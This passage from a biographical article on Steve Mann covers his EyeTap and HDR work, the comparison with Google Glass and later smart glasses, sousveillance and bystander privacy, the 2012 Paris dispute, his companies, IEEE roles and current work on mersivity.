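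Debevec and Malik complained that Mann and Picard had arbitrarily assumed a formula for the response, had not dealt satisfactorily with noise and had used only part of the data. Robertson and colleagues repeated the point about the formula. Mann's patent application already contained the step-by-step procedure, which needs no formula, but the application was not public in 1997. Debevec and Malik's paper brought HDR imaging wide attention.

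### The path of light through an EyeTap

Mann's EyeTap puts a processed picture in front of the wearer's eye while they work, because an HDR picture is of little help to a welder who can only look at it afterwards.

A small mirror sits in front of the eye at a 45-degree angle. Light from the scene strikes the front of the mirror, which sends it sideways into a camera. The camera passes the picture to a computer, which sends an altered version to a display on the opposite side. The display's light strikes the back of the mirror and reflects into the eye. The first reflection swaps left and right, and the second swaps them back.

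The camera's lens is as far from the mirror as the eye is, so it collects the same rays that would have entered the eye. Optically, the camera is where the eye is, although it physically sits to one side. If the computer changes nothing, the wearer should see the same view as without the device.

Many versions use a half-silvered mirror, which lets some of the light straight through. This is safer because the wearer can still see if the electronics fail, but such a device can only add light to the view. An EyeTap can darken a welding arc only if its mirror blocks the direct view completely.

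A camera mounted beside the eye is simpler to build, but it captures the scene from a different position than the eye's. If the camera is 6 centimetres to the side and its picture replaces the wearer's view, an object 10 metres away appears about a third of a degree from its true direction, and a cup half a metre away appears nearly 7 degrees off. Shifting the whole picture can correct the error at only one of these distances, so a wearer whose view is corrected for the distant object would reach almost 6 centimetres to one side of the cup.

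Mann recalled in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in March 2013 that the camera in his first helmet was close to one eye but did not quite match its viewpoint. His brain adapted to the false view, and unpleasant effects continued long after he took the helmet off.

### Mediated reality

The EyeTap produces what Mann calls mediated reality, in which a computer alters what a person sees by adding, removing or changing things. Augmented reality only adds things, as when Mann's shopping list appeared beside the cashier. Virtual reality replaces the surroundings with an artificial scene. Mediated reality includes augmented reality, but it also covers displays that blank out a billboard or dim a welding arc. Sunglasses also dim the view, but they use no computer and dim everything alike.

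In 2012 Mann's group at the University of Toronto demonstrated HDR video for a welding helmet, combining exposures fast enough for the wearer to work while watching the video. The helmet brought together his work on HDR imaging and the EyeTap, since it had to measure an extreme range of light and replace the wearer's direct view.

### Which EyeTap dates from when

Accounts of the EyeTap date it to 1978, 1984 or 1998, partly because they use the name for different devices. Mann dates the start of his work on what he calls Digital Eye Glass to 1978. That work produced the helmet with a camera viewfinder, which the thesis dates to about 1980. Mann describes its camera as out of line with the eye, so the helmet was only a forerunner of the EyeTap.

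Mann was constantly rebuilding that equipment around 1984, and that date most likely refers to one of the later helmets. The 1998 date fits the compact eyewear he made after leaving MIT, which looked much more like a pair of glasses. It is the best date for comparing the EyeTap with Google Glass, and it still puts Mann more than a decade ahead.

### Google Glass and its successors

Google showed Glass to the public in 2012. It had a camera beside the right eye and a small display above the normal line of sight. Mann wrote in his IEEE Spectrum article that he was pleased large companies had taken up wearable computing, but feared they were repeating mistakes he had made decades earlier and might harm some people's eyesight.

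Mann's objections included the misplaced camera and the use of a fixed-focus display for one eye. A lens makes the display appear at a set distance, while the other eye focuses on whatever the wearer is looking at. Because the two eyes normally focus together, Mann expected eye strain. His remedy was a display that stays sharp wherever the eye focuses, which he called an aremac ("camera" spelled backwards).

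The objection about the camera is weaker for Glass than for Mann's early helmet. Glass did not replace the wearer's view with video, so wearers still used ordinary eyesight to reach for a cup. An offset camera is good enough for snapshots, and a message about the weather does not have to line up with anything in the room. The offset matters when a device labels a particular object or changes how it looks. The focusing problem applies to any one-eyed display, though the risk is lower for a wearer who glances at it for a few seconds than for one who looks through it all day.

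Later products suggest that many buyers are content with much less than an EyeTap. The Ray-Ban Meta glasses of 2023 have a camera at one corner of the frame and no display, and EssilorLuxottica, which makes them, reported sales of two million pairs by early 2025. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, released later that year, added a screen, but only for the right eye. The sales figures don't measure eyestrain, and the glasses' ordinary appearance and moderate price probably helped them sell. Still, the figures show that a wearable camera can be useful without sharing the eye's exact viewpoint.

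Apple's Vision Pro, on sale since 2024, is closer to mediated reality. It covers both eyes with screens and shows the room through cameras, so it can remove or change things as well as add them. Its cameras are not where the eyes are, so software corrects the perspective by estimating how far away each object is. This replaces the mirror that Mann used, but the headset weighs more than 600 grams, many times as much as a pair of glasses.

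## The University of Toronto, IEEE roles and present posts

Mann accepted a post in electrical engineering at the University of Toronto before he finished his doctorate. According to an ISEA Archives biography written during his last year as a student, he was due to graduate in summer 1997 and was already starting a Personal Imaging project in Toronto. A 2025 IEEE Spectrum profile, reposted by ISPR, dates his start as a professor to 1998. That date may be right, but the profile also dates his February 1997 article in *Computer* eight months too late. The web page for his 1997 conference demonstration, *Eudaemonic Eye*, lists his MIT address followed by "Now at" and a Toronto email address. He could have added that line at any time after the conference, so it does not establish when he started at Toronto.

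### Laboratory and teaching

Mann's early work in Toronto continued what he had done at MIT. In *University of Toronto WearComp Linux Project*, he described a wearable computer based on Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read and change. He wanted the whole design to be equally open, including the engineering and research. This followed from humanistic intelligence, which requires the wearer to be in control. A wearer who cannot inspect the software has to trust its maker about what happens to the camera's pictures.

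According to a speaker biography from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, Mann set up the world's first "Mobile Apps Lab" in 1999 as part of his course now numbered ECE516. Phone app stores arrived only in 2008, so the claim depends on counting programs for wearable computers as mobile apps. His University of Toronto homepage lists a course on personal imaging (ECE1766) and two laboratories under his direction, one for the EyeTap and one called FL_UI_D.

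His interest in fluids produced the hydraulophone, a musical instrument that the player controls by putting fingers on jets of water. The sound comes from vibrations in the water itself. The ancient water organ, by contrast, used water only to keep air at a steady pressure. The hydraulophone led Mann to coin "absement" for displacement added up over time:

A = ∫ x dt

Holding a key 2 centimetres down for 3 seconds gives an absement of 6 centimetre-seconds, the same as holding it 1 centimetre down for 6 seconds. If water flows into a tank at a rate proportional to how far a valve is open, the water level shows the valve's absement. An ordinary piano key responds mainly to how fast it goes down.

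### The companies

According to Mann's University of Toronto departmental biography, the companies he and his students co-founded are worth more than $1 billion. The biography does not list the companies or explain the figure, and one of the best known of them had failed by 2019.

InteraXon makes and sells Muse, a headband that measures the brain's electrical activity and gives the wearer feedback for meditation and sleep. According to IEEE Spectrum, Mann co-founded the company on the main floor of his Toronto home. The privacy association's biography calls him and two of his students, Chris Aimone and James Fung, founding members. InteraXon usually names Ariel Garten, Trevor Coleman and Aimone as its founders. Garten had worked with Mann on concerts in which brain waves controlled the music, so he has a good claim to a part in the company's origins, but the evidence that he helped build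 the business is weaker.

Meta made augmented reality eyewear and had no connection with Facebook's owner, which took the same name in 2021. Meron Gribetz led the company, which raised its first money from the public on Kickstarter in 2013. *Professor Steve Mann*, a biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit that gave him an award, calls him a co-founder and chief scientist. Press reports generally described Gribetz as the founder and Mann as the chief scientist, which is the safer description. Meta raised $23 million in early 2015 and released a second headset, but it ran out of money in 2018. A new company, Meta View, took over its assets in 2019 and later renamed itself Campfire.

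Blueberry X worked on a miniature sensor that shines near-infrared light into the head. Blood absorbs this light differently when it carries more oxygen, so the returning light indicates brain activity. The Lifeboat Foundation lists Mann as co-founder and chief technology officer from 2019 to 2021, while Future Based's *Inverse Surveillance with Steve Mann* dates his arrival to 2020. Both accounts probably rely on information from him. Blueberry left a much smaller public record than the other two companies, and its later history is unclear.

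### What sousveillance means

"Surveillance" comes from the French for watching over. Mann replaced *sur* ("over") with *sous* ("under") to form "sousveillance", meaning ordinary people recording people in authority. Some accounts date the word to 1998, but Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, traced it to a 2003 article by Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman, who had taken wearable cameras into shops that filmed their customers. Their examples included customers photographing shopkeepers and citizens photographing police officers at the door.

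Sousveillance also differs from blocking cameras, because it leaves the first camera alone and adds another. For World Sousveillance Day, which Doherty described in *Poking the camera's eye*, people were asked to walk up to public surveillance cameras on 24 December and point their own cameras back.

Thomsen argued that sousveillance is not a separate activity from surveillance, which he defined as sufficiently extensive observation that aims to obtain information about a person and is capable of doing so. He considered it plain surveillance when a lone Swedish agent shadows a group of KGB officers in Moscow, or when a poor immigrant stakes out a film star's holiday home to sell pictures to the tabloids. In both cases the watcher has less power than the people being watched, so a difference in power doesn't distinguish sousveillance from surveillance. Openness doesn't either, because a security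 camera with a sign under it is still a surveillance camera.

These counterexamples work only if nothing can be both surveillance and sousveillance. Thomsen assumed this because people who use the word "sousveillance" treat the two as opposites. If sousveillance is a kind of surveillance, the Swedish agent causes no difficulty. In *Beyond the Metaverse*, Mann, Yuan and colleagues (2022) distinguished the two by scale, calling surveillance "big watching" and sousveillance "little watching". This distinction is easier to apply, but it drops the reference to authority, so one neighbour filming another also counts as little watching.

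### From replacing cameras to watching both ways

Mann described the idea in 1997, before the word existed. He proposed that citizens with networked cameras could make government cameras unnecessary. People would look out for friends and relatives through the pictures they sent each other, and no central authority would hold the recordings.

In a message to Ars Electronica's *FleshFactor* discussion list, Mann described his wearable camera as an attempt to turn the Panopticon inside out. In the Panopticon, a prison designed by Jeremy Bentham, inmates never know whether a guard is looking, so they always have to behave. Mann wanted shopkeepers and guards to be equally unsure, so his network included "maybe cyborgs", whose clothing might or might not contain a camera. If one in ten of these garments contained a camera, a shop with 20 such customers would have an 88 percent chance of having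 at least one camera in it (1 − 0.9²⁰).

He also imitated the paperwork of large organisations. In *Computer Architectures for Personal Space*, Mann (2001) set out rules for the employees of his EXISTech Corporation. They had to photograph everyone they did business with, but needed permission from head office before anyone could photograph them. If a shop assistant said that management was responsible for the shop's cameras, a customer who worked for EXISTech could give the same excuse for taking photographs.

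Mann later argued that a system needs both surveillance and sousveillance to be sound. Whoever controls the only recording of a dispute can lose it or release only the part that helps them. When a shop films its customers but forbids them to film, only the shop has evidence for its side, and there is no second recording to check it against.

This is easier to defend than the 1997 proposal, which would have left an empty car park with nobody watching it. But the two sides are still unequal even when each can watch the other. A shop may have dozens of cameras and staff to search the recordings, while a customer has one camera and has to be there to use it.

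### The bystander

A second camera does not help bystanders. A customer who films a security guard may also film someone in the queue who has no power over anybody and never agreed to be filmed.

A 2014 article on body-worn cameras in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* argued that taking someone's picture without explicit consent is morally wrong unless an overriding reason justifies it. The harm is usually small when a private citizen takes the picture, but it grows if others can use the image and the subject can't control what they do with it. Someone who films a person without their knowledge must justify both taking the picture and not asking first. Evidence of police violence might justify both, but a stranger's face in the background would not. Without both justifications, the article argued, the photographer should accept requests for deletion, and it cited Mann's own practice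 as an example.

Mann's practice is a poor model. The deletion form in his thesis asked for a thumbprint, and he could not have guaranteed the deletion of pictures that strangers had already copied from his web page. The form makes sense as satire of an organisation that collects data on its customers, but it is another obstacle for a stranger who wants to be left out.

Mann had already answered similar objections. In SlashGear's *Don't Be Blind On Wearable Cameras Insists AR Genius*, he argued that wearing a camera in a crowded place does not in itself violate privacy if the images are only for personal use. He considered surveillance worse because it can record people even when they are alone. The comparison is fair, but a shop's surveillance does not justify a customer's smaller intrusion. His argument about personal use is stronger, though it does not cover the pictures he put on the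 web in the 1990s.

Philipupillai (2014) reported in *Mann argues for right to sousveillance in MIT Technology Review editorial* that he also regarded bans on wearable computers as discrimination against people who use and rely on them. This argument is persuasive for someone who needs a camera to see, but a visual aid can discard each frame after processing it, so a ban on recording need not prohibit the device.

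Cheap smart glasses have made the bystander's problem more common. The University of Oxford's *Meta glasses privacy protections neglect those being watched* (2026) pointed out that the recording light on Meta's glasses can be hard to spot and does not show how the company processes the pictures. People who notice the light may find it awkward to object, and opt-out gestures leave the work to the bystander. In 2022, Mann, Yuan and colleagues had named control and ownership of worn devices as a central problem. If a large company receives the recordings, a person wearing its glasses may be doing some of its surveillance.

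### The Paris dispute

On 1 July 2012 Mann was at a McDonald's on the Champs-Élysées in Paris with his family. By his account, an employee tried to pull the EyeTap off his head, and staff damaged the papers he had brought to explain it and pushed him out of the restaurant. McDonald's said it had interviewed the staff separately, and that all of them described a polite exchange and denied any physical altercation or damage to his belongings.

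Mann published EyeTap pictures of staff confronting him. He told SlashGear that the device did not normally keep images and had saved these only because damage triggered a security system. The pictures are good evidence of a confrontation but did not resolve the disagreement about force. They also show a problem with his argument about personal use, since the staff could not know when the device would start keeping pictures.

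### Work for the IEEE

Mann has been active in the IEEE for most of his career:

| Year | Role or honour |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Joined as a member |
| 1997 | Helped to found the International Symposium on Wearable Computers |
| 2013 | General chair of the International Symposium on Technology and Society |
| 2018 | Founding member of the Council on Extended Intelligence |
| 2024 | Fellow |
| 2025 | Masaru Ibuka Consumer Technology Award |

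IEEE Spectrum, the IEEE's own magazine, confirms his membership date, his part in founding the wearables symposium, the fellowship and the award, but gives no year for the fellowship. The Lifeboat Foundation specifies that he was publications chair of the first symposium. Its listing of him as a Senior Member, the grade below Fellow, is evidently out of date. His departmental biography lists the 2013 symposium and the council, a joint project of the IEEE Standards Association and the MIT Media Lab that promotes technology that serves people rather than replacing them.

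Mann received the Ibuka award, which Sony sponsors, in Las Vegas in January 2025 for his work on wearable computing and sousveillance. Earlier winners include Martin Cooper, who led the development of the first handheld mobile phone, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. The award is strong evidence of Mann's standing among engineers. Thomas Coughlin's praise in Forbes is weaker, less independent evidence, because Coughlin was the IEEE's president in 2024 and had written the 2022 paper with Mann.

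### Posts in 2026

Mann is a tenured full professor in the University of Toronto's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. The department's biography and the university's research directory and media listing all support this.

The forestry cross-appointment is less certain, but it is likely because IEEE Spectrum described it as current in August 2025. The university's own listings do not confirm it, and the research directory gives only the engineering appointment. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists the cross-appointment, but places it in a Faculty of Forestry, a detail that is probably old because that faculty became part of the architecture faculty in 2019.

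Mann's Stanford post is less clearly current. The Lifeboat Foundation calls him a "Full Visiting Professor" of electrical engineering there but gives no dates. Visiting posts are usually temporary, and his Toronto biography does not mention this one.

His homepage lists him as chief scientist of both the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups at Toronto's Rotman School of Management, and Meta. This passage dates from about 2015, because it describes Meta's $23 million funding round as recent, although news of his 2025 award appears above it. He clearly no longer works for the original Meta, and the Creative Destruction Lab role should not be treated as current without newer evidence.

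His role at MannLab, his own company for developing inventions, is better documented. The Lifeboat Foundation names him as MannLab's chairman, and *Metaverse and eXtended uniVerse (XV)* (El Saddik, Lamberti and colleagues, 2024), an introduction he co-wrote as a guest editor, lists his affiliation as MannLab Canada and the University of Toronto.

### Mersive technology

Mann's current work centres on what he calls mersive technology, or mersivity. Mann, Condry and colleagues defined it in *27th Annual Mersivity / Water-HCI Symposium*, the proceedings of an August 2025 meeting on a Toronto beach, as technology that connects people to each other and to their surroundings.

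The definition builds on *Advancing Technology for Humanity and Earth (+Water+Air)* (January 2025), which treats extended reality as a bridge between the physical world, the virtual world of artificial intelligence and the social world. The 2022 paper had already arranged these as three axes, labelled atoms, bits and genes. A swim in an icy lake is almost entirely physical, and a shared virtual world is virtual and social. A group swim with eyewear that shows the swimmers maps, safety messages and each other's warnings combines all three.

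Mann gave a more practical test in a statement on the student Mersivity Society's page. Mersive technology can immerse a person, as virtual reality does, but a person can also immerse it in seawater without breaking it. He argued that people afraid of damaging a device will stay out of the lake, and will then care less about protecting the lake. A virtual reality headset fails because it shuts out the surroundings and would not survive the water. A phone in a waterproof case passes the second part, but not the first if its owner looks at the screen for the whole swim.

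The August 2025 proceedings describe the vessel as the earliest "cyborg" technology, older than clothing or the wheel. Mann calls such things "vironments", boundaries between people and their environment. A raft puts its user in touch with the water but contains no computer, so mersivity now extends well beyond wearable computing. In 2023, SwimOP's *Yu Yuan (President, IEEE Standars Association) and Steve Mann to present Mersivity* used the word as another name for humanistic intelligence, which does require a computer. The newer definition describes a goal but gives no measure of how well a device connects people to their surroundings.

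Much of Mann's work now involves water. Mann, who ran for mayor of Toronto in 2023, has helped volunteers clean up the Peter Street Basin, a neglected pool connected to Lake Ontario. In *27th Annual Mersivity / Water-HCI Symposium December Edition*, Mann, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed turning it into a place where people with disabilities could reach the lake, and a base for research and teaching. They also called for a right to be a "non-cyborg", which would protect people who don't want wearable technology, alongside the right to be a cyborg. In his earlier writing on discrimination, Mann had mostly defended people who wear it.

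In January 2026 Mann published *Mersivity* (2026) in IEEE Consumer Electronics Magazine with Cooper, Coughlin and other co-authors. On 30 March he co-hosted a symposium at the University of Toronto, Mersivity (2026), with demonstrations of wearables, brain-computer interfaces and health technology. Mann, who turned 64 in June 2026, told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that he had no plans to retire and expected to do his best work between the ages of 65 and 85.
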